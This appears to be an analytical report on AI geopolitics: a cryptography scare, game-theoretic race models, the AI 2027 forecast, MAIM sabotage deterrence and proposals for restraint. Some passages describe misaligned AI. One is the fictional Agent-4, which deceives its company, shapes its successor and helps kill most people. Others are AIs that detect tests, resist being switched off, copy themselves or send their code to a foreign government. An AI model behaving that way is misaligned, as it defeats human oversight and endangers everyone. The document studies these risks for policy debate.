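There is no public evidence that anyone has used the weaknesses, but investors reacted as if someone might. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Bitcoin "plunged" while shares in cybersecurity companies "soared". By 3 December, Bitcoin was at a two-year low. Bitcoin was an obvious worry because people prove they own coins with signatures based on a 256-bit elliptic curve, and anyone who could forge those signatures could spend other people's coins.

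Hours after the American warning, four wallets untouched since Bitcoin's first year each moved 50 coins to newer, safer types of address, as Tsai (2026) records in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. Many early wallets left their public keys visible on Bitcoin's ledger, while most newer addresses hide the key until the owner spends the coins. Whatever else was affecting the price, the owners of those four wallets seem to have taken the threat seriously.

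Poor communication made the alarm worse. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, confirmed that the company had received a briefing and told people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Shostack (2026) notes in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* that Prince later retreated to telling people to follow the NSA's guidelines. By 5 December, the alarm was serious enough that an American official told people they did not have to hoard food.

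The repairs could cause disruption too. Soghoian fears a rushed replacement of cryptography across the economy, without the years of planning and testing that preceded the year 2000 computer problem. Some devices can't accept new algorithms and will need new hardware. But much of the work is under way. Whitehouse said post-quantum encryption already protects about 70 percent of British internet traffic.

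Unlike Britain, China and Russia seem to have known only what was said publicly. The Chinese state broadcaster's *NSA and Big Tech sound alarm over AI threat to encryption* (CGTN, 2026) relayed the American companies' warning. Antipov's *Все обсуждали Anthropic, а спецслужбы молчали о другом* (2026), on the Russian technology site SecurityLab, covered the British confirmation. Neither government is known to have responded officially by 5 December. A month earlier, China's foreign ministry had called for new United Nations rules on the cybersecurity risks of AI after Britain said China was likely to use AI for hacking, according to Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026).

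The official statements were meant to calm Americans, but they might worry Beijing. They celebrate American leadership and call current frontier models "Super Intelligence", a term for AI that is far better than the best humans at almost everything, which these models are not. Chinese officials can't check whether the United States is reading their messages, because the United States would keep the evidence secret. If they assume the worst, they may rush to replace their codes or spend more on AI that can break American codes.

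These discoveries are still far from a wonder weapon, because reading a rival's messages would not destroy its submarines or supply the factories and troops needed to defeat it. The public was also unusually lucky that fear of quantum computers had already led governments to prepare replacements for the vulnerable systems. If AI had instead found a practical attack on the post-quantum standards, the organisations quickest to adopt them would have had to start again.

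## Models of a superpower race that ends in dominance, war or loss of control

A government that sees a rival gaining an unbeatable advantage may decide to fight while it still can. James Fearon, the political scientist who expects nuclear deterrence to survive AGI, explained the logic in his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*. War is costly for both sides, so there is nearly always a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. They may miss it because each side hides or exaggerates its strength, or because one side can't convince the other that it will keep the bargain.

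A declining state may start a preventive war because nobody can hold a rising state to its promises once it is strong. This can happen even if the declining state is content with the present arrangement and neither side has misjudged the other's strength.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows when fighting makes sense. Two states share a prize worth 1 in each period. The rising state would win a war today with probability p₁ and a war in any of the N later periods with probability p₂. The winner of a war keeps the whole prize from then on. C is the damage that fighting today would do to the declining state, in units of one period's prize.

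If the declining state fights now, it can expect (N + 1)(1 − p₁) − C. If it waits, the most the rising state can offer is all of today's prize, worth 1. After that, the rising state can threaten war to cut the other's share to about 1 − p₂ a period. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + N(1 − p₂), and the declining state fights when:

N(p₂ − p₁) > p₁ + C

Suppose the rising state's chance of winning goes from 0.5 to 0.9 and there are five later periods. For the declining state, fighting is worth 3 − C and waiting is worth 1.5, so it fights if C is below 1.5. But if the rising state could commit to an equal split in all six periods, waiting would be worth 3, and the declining state would have no reason to fight, however small C was.

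The prospect of nuclear retaliation would push C far above 1.5. If losing several cities were as bad as losing the prize for 50 periods, the declining state would fight only if it expected more than 126 periods of weakness. Beliefs about AGI matter because a country in ordinary decline can hope to recover, while one that foresees permanent domination might expect hundreds of such periods.

But most governments care less about the distant future. If each period counted for 10 percent less than the one before, all later periods together would be worth only nine times the present one. The declining state would then fight only if C was below 3.1. Leaders who feared for their lives or their country's existence might not weigh the future so calmly.

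Rendall and colleagues mention arguments that AGI could also help countries monitor arms control agreements and bind themselves to commitments. If it did so before one side became dominant, it would remove the main motive for preventive war.

### From a widening gap to three outcomes

In *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), Alex Amadori and colleagues apply similar reasoning to a race for superintelligence. They model what would happen without an international agreement to prevent dangerous AI. Some of them work for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence.

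They also assume that AI will take over the main bottlenecks in AI research, after which everything of strategic importance depends on how good a country's best AI is at improving AI. The country with the best AI then improves its AI fastest, so its lead can only grow, as in Sytsma's intelligence explosions. Finally, they assume that a large enough lead in AI research brings overwhelming military power. The table shows how each actor's options change as the gap grows.

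| Gap | Leading superpower | Trailing superpower | Middle powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Race with heavy state support | Race with heavy state support | Withhold supplies, make threats or choose a side |
| Widening | Press on and try to hide its progress | Attack before it is too late, or keep racing and hope | Hope that their side wins without a war |
| Overwhelming | Dominate, if it still controls its AI | No effective response | Depend on the winner's goodwill |

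If the trailing superpower realises that it is going to lose and has one last chance to stop the leader, it attacks the leader's AI programme, and the conflict grows into a highly destructive war. If it fails to act in time, the leader's AI becomes powerful enough to give the leader a decisive strategic advantage. The leader then dominates the world permanently if people still control the AI. If they have lost control, humanity goes extinct or is permanently disempowered, meaning that people survive but no longer decide their own future.

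Amadori and colleagues think a strike on the leader is likely if AI progress is easy to predict or easy for rivals to see. This gives the leader a reason to keep its work secret, although openness usually makes arms control easier. Secrecy may prevent an attack, but it also makes outsiders less likely to notice if the leader's AI is unsafe.

Before launching a preventive attack, the trailing country would need to know how advanced its rival's AI was and understand the danger it posed. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, considers the case of China. Spies might tell Beijing how advanced American AI was, but it would be much harder to predict what that AI could do to China. China might notice too late if progress was too fast, and the United States might never gain a decisive advantage if it was too slow. A preventive attack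 therefore requires progress at some speed in between, and a Chinese government that judges the danger correctly or overestimates it.

Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay a superpower by refusing to supply chips or chipmaking machines. Amadori and colleagues still think middle powers have little influence over the race, because they expect the superpowers to build their own supply chains within a few years. That seems too dismissive, because a delay that long could decide a race that lasts only a few years.

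A middle power with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them against a dangerous AI project. The threat would be hard to believe, because nobody could say exactly which experiment was dangerous enough to trigger it, and the country would have no smaller punishment to try first.

The remaining option is the "Vassal's Wager", in which a middle power allies itself with a superpower and hopes it wins. For the wager to succeed, the superpower must reach superintelligence first, avoid a major war, keep control of its AI and then respect an ally that can no longer resist it. If the superpower had an even chance of getting there first and an 80 percent chance of each of the other three, the wager would succeed about one time in four.

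The three outcomes follow almost directly from the assumptions. With no agreement and a gap that can only widen, the race has to continue until one side's AI is overwhelming or somebody stops it by force. In these models, followers never copy fast enough to stay competitive, and nuclear weapons never prevent the leader from using its advantage. Chinese companies have so far stayed within months of American ones, which is evidence against an ever-widening gap. But AI research still depends on people, so that assumption has not been properly tested.

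Amadori and colleagues argue that fast AI progress should be easier to forecast than most things because a single factor decides nearly everything. Relying on one factor makes the model simple, but a country could be far ahead in AI research and still lack the other things that Bauschard thinks domination requires.

They are less confident about what would happen if AI progress leveled off. Weaker AI could still undermine nuclear deterrence, concentrate wealth through automation or help manipulate the public on a massive scale. Democracies would be especially vulnerable to this manipulation. Middle powers would lose diplomatic influence if foreign companies automated much of their economies.

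The model combines two views that experts usually hold separately. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, calls them the dominance doctrine, the view that the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI will become overwhelmingly powerful, and the extinction doctrine, the view that people will lose control of such AI. In the model, supporters of the two doctrines can both be right about what AI will be able to do, and they disagree only about whether its makers will still control it.

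### Why countries might run a race they expect to regret

The prisoner's dilemma, from game theory, is one possible explanation for why governments would choose to race even if the race is likely to end in war or loss of control. In this dilemma, each player does better by being selfish, whatever the other does, but if both are selfish, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the race as a series of games between the United States and China. The first is a single-round prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but the equilibrium, the outcome that neither side can improve on by changing only its own choice, is mutual sabotage. The next table illustrates this structure with invented payoffs, listing the American payoff first. Here r is the harm that each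 decision to sabotage does to both countries, for example by making an AI disaster more likely.

| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **United States cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1 − r, 4 − r |
| **United States sabotages** | 4 − r, 1 − r | 2 − 2r, 2 − 2r |

If r is zero, each country does better by sabotaging, whatever the other does. The United States gets 4 instead of 3 if China cooperates, and 2 instead of 1 if China sabotages. China faces the same choice, so both sabotage and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated.

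Root then adds wonder weapons, repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes, and finds that each makes the rivalry more intense or less stable. The result for repeated rounds is surprising, because repetition often helps rivals cooperate by letting them punish cheating in later rounds.

That threat works only if another round is likely. Suppose r is zero and each side would respond to one act of sabotage by sabotaging forever. In the example, each side is then better off cooperating only if, after each round, there is at least an even chance of another. A wonder weapon could make another round unlikely, since the country that got it first might end the game.

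The outlook improves when Root includes risks that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse of AI, its spread to dangerous actors, and misalignment, in which AI pursues goals its makers did not intend. These risks could make it worthwhile for the two governments to cooperate against the spread of AGI. In the table, cooperation becomes better for each side once r is above 1. When r is 1.5, a country facing a cooperative rival gets 3 by cooperating and 2.5 by sabotaging.

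Cooperation might still come too late. If r began at 0.25 and rose by 0.25 each round, sabotage would be advantageous for the first three rounds, and one country might already have AGI by then. Governments would also have to believe in the risks, because even real harm would not change their choices if they ignored it.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) uses a related game to study such beliefs. Two countries choose once, at the same time, between a baseline strategy and a faster one that neglects safety. Exactly one country develops AGI and receives a payoff A, while the other receives B, the benefit of adopting the technology later. AGI developed with the faster strategy carries higher risks.

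Suppose that a country that accelerates alone always wins, and that two countries making the same choice have equal chances. Let the payoff be A = 10 for winning and B = 2 for losing, and suppose that AGI from the faster strategy reduces each country's payoff by c. If both hold back, each can expect 6. A country that accelerates alone gets 10 − c, which is an improvement only if c is below 4. But if a country expects its rival to accelerate, it does better to accelerate too, whatever the value of c, because it then gets 6 − c instead of 2 − c.

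At a cost of 5, therefore, restraint and racing are both stable. If each country trusts the other to hold back, both hold back and get 6, but if each expects the other to race, both race and get 1. This is close to the main finding of Abraham and colleagues, that when the perceived risks are greater than the first-mover advantage, countries may still race but cooperation becomes more stable. For restraint to hold, both governments have to see the danger, and each has to know that the other sees it. A Chinese leader who privately feared AGI but thought Washington did not would still have reason to race.

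*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a harsher situation, the "suicide region", in which each country expects to lose by deploying AGI first but to lose more if its rival does. For example, if winning the race is worth −2 and coming second is worth −5, a country that is sure its rival will go ahead prefers to win. Standard investment theory predicts that countries would wait when a technology is this uncertain, but the fear of coming second leads them to race.

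In the paper's model, voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because a promise to stop doesn't change these payoffs. But in Abraham's game, reassurance alone can prevent a race once the risks are high, because neither country wants to race if the other is holding back. The difference depends largely on whether a government thinks coming second would be nearly as bad as a catastrophe, or worse.

According to surveys cited in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers see at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or a similarly severe disaster. The paper models a race between two countries, weighing the harm of a catastrophe against the winner's advantage, uncertainty about the technology and the gap between the countries. It finds four possible "worlds", depending on whether racing, restraint or some mixture is stable. In "Preemption", racing is the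 only stable outcome, even if both governments think it will probably end in ruin. This world is most common when the two countries are nearly level.

However, a wide gap between rivals carries a risk of war. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a country can race to superintelligence without a serious risk of great-power war only if at least one of three conditions holds: its rivals don't understand what is at stake, it can keep the project secret, or its rivals think they can still win. The paper considers secrecy probably impossible at the necessary scale, and if countries are racing because superintelligence is so important, their rivals have not overlooked it. That leaves only the third condition, which requires a contest close enough that rivals think they can still win.

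Together, the two papers describe a trade-off between preventing an attack and developing AGI safely. The follower has less reason to attack when the contest is close, but both countries then have more reason to neglect safety. A wide lead lets the leader slow down, but the follower may attack because it is running out of time. American policy aims for a wide lead, so it is more likely to prevent a reckless rush at the end of the race than to prevent an attack.

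A democracy that avoids war and keeps control of its AI is still in danger. Katzke and Futerman, like Cass-Beggs and da Mota, think that whoever controlled such a system would probably be too powerful for the country's checks and balances to restrain.

### AI 2027 and its record

Games of this kind have no dates, so events can't easily prove them wrong. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, is a forecast told as a story, with a date for each development. They prepared it using about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but the dates by which they thought it had an even chance of arriving were somewhat later.

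The leading company in the story is OpenBrain, a fictional American firm whose competitors are three to nine months behind. In mid-2026 China's best company, DeepCent, is about six months behind, and China has about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power. The Chinese government then begins to nationalise AI research. It merges the country's best teams and sends most new chips to a guarded zone beside a nuclear power station.

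By January 2027, a model called Agent-2 has tripled the speed at which OpenBrain improves its algorithms. In February, Chinese agents use an insider's access to steal the model, copying it in pieces from about 25 servers in under two hours. An AI monitoring system detects the unusual traffic too late. The American president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, but DeepCent's most important computers have no outside connections and suffer little damage. Both countries move forces towards Taiwan.

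The theft closes the gap in models but not in chips, so OpenBrain soon pulls ahead again. In March it runs 200,000 copies of its next model, Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. OpenBrain's algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI, because experiments and other bottlenecks slow the research, but that is still fast enough that a stolen model quickly goes out of date.

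The story splits after OpenBrain builds Agent-4, which works against the company while appearing to obey. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain learns that something is wrong but keeps using Agent-4 because it fears losing to China. Agent-4 shapes its successor to serve Agent-4's goals. The American and Chinese AIs later make a sham peace, and in 2030 they kill nearly everyone.

In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds safer models whose reasoning people can follow. The United States keeps its lead and reaches superintelligence under human control, but a small committee of officials and executives gains extraordinary power. Neither ending includes a war between the superpowers, although the American lead over China widens for months. Kokotajlo's team evidently thought a frightened country that was falling behind would steal, bargain or give way before it attacked, whereas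 Amadori's team expects it to strike.

Kokotajlo and Lifland have since moved their forecasts both earlier and later. The table shows their estimates over time of when AI could take over a leading company's programming work, the step that begins the rapid progress in the story.

| When | What changed |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | The median moved about a year and a half later |
| February 2026 | Progress in 2025 turned out to be about 65 percent as fast as in the story |
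| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| Mid-2026 | The estimates moved slightly earlier again |

The 65 percent figure comes from AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and applies to quantitative predictions. Different ways of combining the main categories give between 58 and 66 percent. Counting each prediction separately gives a median of 84 percent, though Lifland and Kokotajlo consider that a worse measure. At 65 percent of the predicted pace, the leap from automated programming to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of happening within 2027.

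Kokotajlo later changed his mind after AI began to complete longer programming tasks sooner than expected, according to *AI 2027 Tracker*, an outside review of 53 predictions. It rated 27 as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, four as behind, and 13 as just beginning to come true. It was too early to test the other nine. These categories leave plenty of room for judgment, since a prediction can be on track without having come true.

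Some early critics have also become more impressed. Forecasters at FutureSearch studied the team's models before publication. They found the story far-fetched and expected research bottlenecks, commercial pressures and government intervention to slow progress. A year later, they wrote that many of its specific predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved towards FutureSearch's more cautious dates during 2025, then moved back in early 2026.

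This is a good record for a technology forecast, but it is weaker evidence of how well the story predicts government behavior. China's lag in models and its share of computing power have been close to the story's figures. American companies are closer together than Kokotajlo's team expected, with the leaders at most about two months apart in early 2026. Beijing has not visibly merged China's AI companies, and Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI still release competing models. The story sets the theft of Agent-2 and everything after it in 2027, so its account of international conflict remains almost entirely untested.

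### Three ways to lose a race

Rendall and colleagues argue in their October 2026 paper that a race to superintelligence would expose the United States to three dangers: losing the race, starting a war, or people losing control of AI. International relations scholars have long studied arms races that end in defeat or war, but have paid much less attention to a race in which the weapon might defeat both sides.

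They doubt that a country would start a preventive war over AI research today. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, and politicians are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. A cyberattack might not stop a rival's programme, and bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power. It is hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war to stop something that looks as harmless as writing software.

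These reasons would weaken as AI became more impressive. Washington already uses the term "Super Intelligence" for today's best models, so foreign leaders may soon stop treating the idea as fiction. Rendall and colleagues add that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis. They think a country might accept that risk again if it could see that its rival's AI was in an intelligence explosion. A race would also increase tension over Taiwan, where a war could start without anyone deciding to attack an AI project.

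A government that thinks superintelligence is fantasy won't go to war to prevent it, but it won't spend much on safety either. Its disbelief therefore makes war less likely but increases the risk of losing control.

Control could fail because training rewards an AI for what it does, while its makers learn little about why it does it. An AI whose goal is to help people and one whose only goal is to earn rewards may behave identically during training, then differently when they have more freedom. Tests may not reveal the difference, since the best models can often detect when they are being tested. An AI could harm people without hating them, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and no risk of being switched off.

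Switching off a superintelligence might also be impossible. It could copy itself across the internet, break into important systems or persuade people to leave it running. Rendall and colleagues quote a suggestion that it might send its code to a weak foreign government and promise to help that government dominate the world. International rivalry would make this more likely to work, because a government losing the race would have a strong reason to accept.

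Researchers disagree about how likely any of this is. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40 percent saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, but such AI need not be superintelligent or impossible to stop. Fearon questions whether anyone can usefully analyse a superintelligence that people can't yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a danger can be hard to imagine without being improbable, and point out that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine.

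Racing would increase the danger because safe AGI takes longer to build than unsafe AGI. A race would leave less time for safety research, divert money from it and discourage countries from sharing what they learn. The least careful developer could also decide the outcome for everybody. If ten developers each had a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, and their mistakes were independent, the chance that at least one would go ahead with such a system would be about 65 percent.

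In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner draws the opposite conclusion from the same danger, arguing that a comfortable lead would let the United States spend some of its time on safety, then oversee an international safety system from a position of strength. The "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027* works roughly this way.

Rendall and colleagues object that the plan needs several things to go right. China has to hold off attacking while the United States develops superintelligence. It then has to accept American terms, or the United States has to disarm it with tolerable losses. The American government also has to care enough about safety to give up part of its lead, and they see little sign of this in the Trump administration. Their last objection depends on who is president, but any administration would face the problem of surviving the period before victory.

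They also find hope in the fact that no country gains if its rival loses control of AI. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A country that found a reliable way to control advanced AI would have a similar reason to share it. But research on making AI follow instructions can also make it more useful to an army, so some discoveries would be harder to share than the locks were.

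### Could faster development be safer?

Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could make the world more stable because it would shorten the uncertain period before AGI, which she considers the most dangerous. Her chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, *Racing Toward Clarity*, challenges the usual assumption that speed increases the risk of war.

The argument depends on how much a race would increase the danger in each of those years. If the chance of war during the uncertain period is 2 percent a year, the total risk over ten years is about 18 percent. Shortening the period to five years would cut the total to about 10 percent if the yearly risk stayed the same. But if racing doubled the yearly risk to 4 percent, the total would return to about 18 percent, and if it tripled the yearly risk, the total would be about 27 percent. Kreps's conclusion therefore holds only if racing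 shortens the period by a larger factor than it raises the yearly risk.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, takes the other side in the same collection in *Unbridled AI Competition Invites Disaster*. The contributors disagree over whether the ambiguous period before AGI or the rapid race is more dangerous. The risk of losing control of AI makes Kreps's case harder to defend, because shortening the uncertain period also leaves less time for safety research. A delay that slightly increased the risk of war could still be worthwhile if it greatly reduced the chance of building an AI that nobody could control.

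The arrival of AGI might not end the uncertainty either. Governments would still hide their most useful AI capabilities, even if AI improved human judgment in a crisis, as Kreps and others hope. Rendall and colleagues describe a country that enters a confrontation without knowing that its rival has already broken into its computer systems. Both countries might think they would win. The attacker couldn't correct the victim's mistake without revealing the break-in, which would allow the victim to repair its systems. Fearon's first explanation for war, in which states hide their true strength, would apply to such a crisis even if neither side was rising or declining.

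Kreps also disagrees with Amadori and colleagues about the effect of clear information. Kreps expects it to calm rivals, while Amadori and colleagues expect visible progress to provoke an attack. Each could be right in some circumstances. China would have less reason to attack if clearer information showed that its nuclear forces were still safe, but it would have a deadline for acting if the information showed that those forces would be useless within a year.

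## Proposals to keep a breakthrough from starting a war

The best-known plan for avoiding a war over superintelligence relies on the threat of sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that any state making an aggressive bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to attack. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

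"Superintelligence Strategy", published in March 2025, presents its plan as an alternative to three others. It argues that leaving AI unregulated would put dangerous models in the hands of terrorists. It argues that a voluntary pause would collapse because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it, and nobody could check who was cheating. It also argues that an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence would be visible from space, and that China would not wait for it to finish.

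### How Mutual Assured AI Malfunction would work

A project becomes a target when a rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk. The rival doesn't need to know whether the project's owner would control the resulting AI, because a superintelligence could dominate the rival if controlled and destroy it if not.

The most likely trigger is what Hendrycks and colleagues call an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does AI research with no people involved. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that is a world-class researcher and works 100 times as fast as a person. Even if bottlenecks limited the overall speedup to tenfold, a decade of progress would take a year.

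The response would start quietly and become more violent only if the milder measures failed.

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Spying | Hacking developers' phones and workplace messages |
| Covert sabotage | Bribing or blackmailing insiders to corrupt training data, or making chips fail more often |
| Open cyberattack | Disabling a data centre's cooling or power supply, or deleting code |
| Physical attack | Striking a data centre or its power station |
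| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centres, or threatening targets unrelated to AI |

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They expect the threat to work because AI projects are much easier to damage than to protect. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and it would be very hard to expand later. Rivals could also sabotage it during construction.

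A government has little reason to attempt AI dominance if it expects rivals to sabotage the attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore think Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) needs only a shared understanding of the situation, not long treaty negotiations, and that it already describes relations between the AI superpowers. They do not want the standoff to last for decades. The threat of sabotage would give each side a reason to accept inspections, which could eventually replace that threat.

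They still want governments to maintain it deliberately. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other, and a similar understanding could discourage fortified data centres. They also want companies to build large data centres far from cities. Inspectors could separate dangerous projects from ordinary AI services, perhaps using an AI that reads a company's code and reports only whether the company is breaking the rules.

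### Would a rival see the danger and be able to stop it?

Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show whether its chips are serving customers or doing AI research, and that can change from one day to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues expect spies to find this out. They write that one undiscovered flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, a messaging program, would be enough to get into most AI companies.

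A government might learn from that what a company is doing, but not when to act. By August 2026, Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development, always with some human direction. A recursion is fully autonomous by definition, so a rival could watch that share climb to 95 percent without having seen one, though the last 5 percent might hardly matter by then. Ord's result makes the judgment even harder, since no record of past progress can prove that an explosion is coming.

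The rival would also have to decide quickly. If research were running at ten times its old speed, work that once took about seven months would be done in the three weeks the rival spent checking a spy's report.

Sabotage has to do lasting damage to stop an AI project. Stuxnet, which Hendrycks and colleagues use as their example of covert sabotage, slowed Iran's nuclear programme without ending it. If each operation sets an AI project back two months and the saboteur needs six months to prepare the next one, the project still gains four months of progress every half-year, so work that should take two years takes nearly three. To halt the project, each operation would have to undo everything achieved since the last one.

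Destroying a data centre would do more damage. But American companies have many others, and they could move a backup copy of a model to another site. China has much less computing power in reserve, so the United States could cripple China's AI industry with far fewer attacks than China would need to do the same to America's. "Mutual" therefore overstates how equal the threat is.

Another weakness of covert sabotage as a deterrent is that the target may mistake it for an accident. Training runs often fail on their own, which Hendrycks and colleagues count as an advantage because it hides the saboteur. But a company that blames a bug will try again. To deter the company's government, the saboteur would have to reveal the attack, and the company could then find and fix the vulnerability.

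### Would each side know the other's red line?

Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. Publishing the steps a rival would take would help, but the leading side still wouldn't know which project would provoke the first step, because that depends on what the rival finds unacceptable.

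Governments have reasons to be vague about what would make them act against a rival's AI project. If China announced that it would act when AI did 90 percent of an American company's research, the company could stop at 89 percent or change how it counted. If China set the threshold much lower, it would have to attack over work that looks harmless or admit that it had been bluffing.

The risk of a mistake also grows with the number of rivals, since any of them can decide to act. If five governments each had a 5 percent chance a year of mistaking a harmless project for a dangerous one, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 23 percent a year. Inspections would reduce this risk more than spying would, because an inspector can ask questions. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade companies and governments to admit inspectors, which may be the threat's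 most useful effect.

Some leads would never cross a red line. In Sytsma's model, a country can pull ahead for decades through deployment and investment in hardware, without an intelligence explosion. A rival would have no obvious moment to attack and no single project to target.

### Would sabotage stay limited?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing to AGI, accept that deterrence of this kind would prevent a race if it worked. But they worry that if AI projects become very hard to sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which they consider dangerously unstable.

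*Superintelligence Strategy* gives a partial answer, which is that fortified sites would still depend on people whom a rival could recruit, and that the two sides could agree not to build them. But AI companies can protect themselves against hackers without fortified sites, by using models such as Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Hendrycks and colleagues also want those companies to guard their models more closely against terrorists. A company would then have to keep out terrorists while remaining vulnerable to Chinese intelligence, and better security could end that vulnerability without anyone intending to upset the balance.

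An example with invented numbers shows why the threat of escalation matters so much. Suppose a government values success at 10 and would lose 2, for a ruined data centre and a wasted year, if sabotage stopped the project. It should go ahead unless the chance of being stopped is above 83 percent, which few saboteurs could promise. If sabotage would instead lead to a war in which the government would lose 50, it should hold back once the chance is above 17 percent. MAIM deters best when both sides expect sabotage to escalate, which is also when an actual attack would do the most harm.

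History gives mixed support to the claim that rivals would act. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the philosopher Bertrand Russell once proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States attacked neither country, although both were far weaker than China is now. Israel did bomb Iraq's Osirak reactor, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. A leader who knew this history might reasonably bet that a rival would do no more than complain, spy and steal.

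### Riding out the transition

Frelinger and Mueller think the belief in an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage is itself dangerous because it drives an all-out race. Their AGI Rideout strategy, published by RAND in April 2026, draws on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. They want to make the American AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons.

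Spare data centres and backup power would make an attack on American AI less tempting. The nearest Cold War parallel is second-strike capability, which leaves an enemy little to gain by attacking first. With good defences, the United States could come second in some part of AI without losing a war over it, so Washington would be under less pressure to race or to strike first. The plan does not depend on Chinese agreement or on a correct guess about when AGI will arrive.

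Frelinger and Mueller's proposal conflicts with MAIM because they want AI projects to survive attacks, while Hendrycks and colleagues want them to stay vulnerable so that nobody dares to bid for dominance. If the United States protected its AI industry and kept racing, China could lose its milder options and be left with the missile threats that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear. China could also see the spare data centres as preparation for a bid for dominance.

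The weakest assumption behind resilience is that defences can keep up. If a rival produces one important new weapon a year and each takes four months to counter, the United States is exposed for a third of the time. If the rival produces one every month, the United States is always exposed to about four. Resilience is a good plan for the gradual progress that Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe, but a much weaker one for a sudden jump.

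### Promising not to dominate

A leader could also try to seem less frightening, a strategy Patell and Guest call restraint. The United States would decide not to threaten its rivals' survival, even if its AI made that easy, and would try to convince them of this before they felt driven to attack. Like any rising state, it would have difficulty making the promise believable.

Promises are easy to make, so Patell and Guest look for signals that put something at stake for the sender. A president could tie America's hands, as this approach is known, by publicly promising to use powerful AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty, so that breaking the promise would damage the country's reputation. This works only if the damage would be greater than the gain from cheating. If the damage is 5 and the gain from dominating a rival is 100, an aggressive government would make the promise,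 wait until it was strong enough, and break it.

Ordinary penalties look especially weak here. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the country benefited. Other governments usually punish cheats in later dealings, but a country that dominated them could ignore the punishment. Patell and Guest call this the "power shift problem": what restrains the United States today might do little to restrain it once it is much more powerful. Even a huge sum pledged as a guarantee could look trivial after years of AI-driven growth.

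There is also a "type shift problem", which is that a government's intentions can change. A Chinese official might trust the current president but worry about the next one, or expect any president to become more aggressive as domination came within reach. Past conduct is a poor guide to how an official would use that kind of power, because none has ever held it.

Patell and Guest's strongest tools are "foreclosure guarantees", which would make domination very hard or impossible instead of just less worthwhile. For example, the United States might build a system that couldn't run certain cyberattacks without a key held by another country. Beijing would then not need to trust the president, but it would still need to know that no unrestricted copy existed, and nobody can prove that about a set of files. Patell and Guest treat the more ambitious mechanisms as speculative, and also consider measures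 that could start sooner, such as writing respect for sovereignty into the specifications that guide AI models' behaviour.

The case for restraint is stronger if rivals are uncertain. Imagine that Beijing sees a 40 percent chance that AI can bring a decisive strategic advantage, a 50 percent chance that the United States would be the one to get it, and a 50 percent chance that Washington would then use it to crush China. Multiplied together, these give a 10 percent risk that China is crushed. If U.S. restraint lowered the last probability from 50 to 20 percent, the overall risk would fall to 4 percent. If Beijing would start a war over a 5 percent risk but not a 4 percent one, it would stay at peace even though it still didn't trust Washington. Restraint could also be temporary if Beijing expected to catch up.

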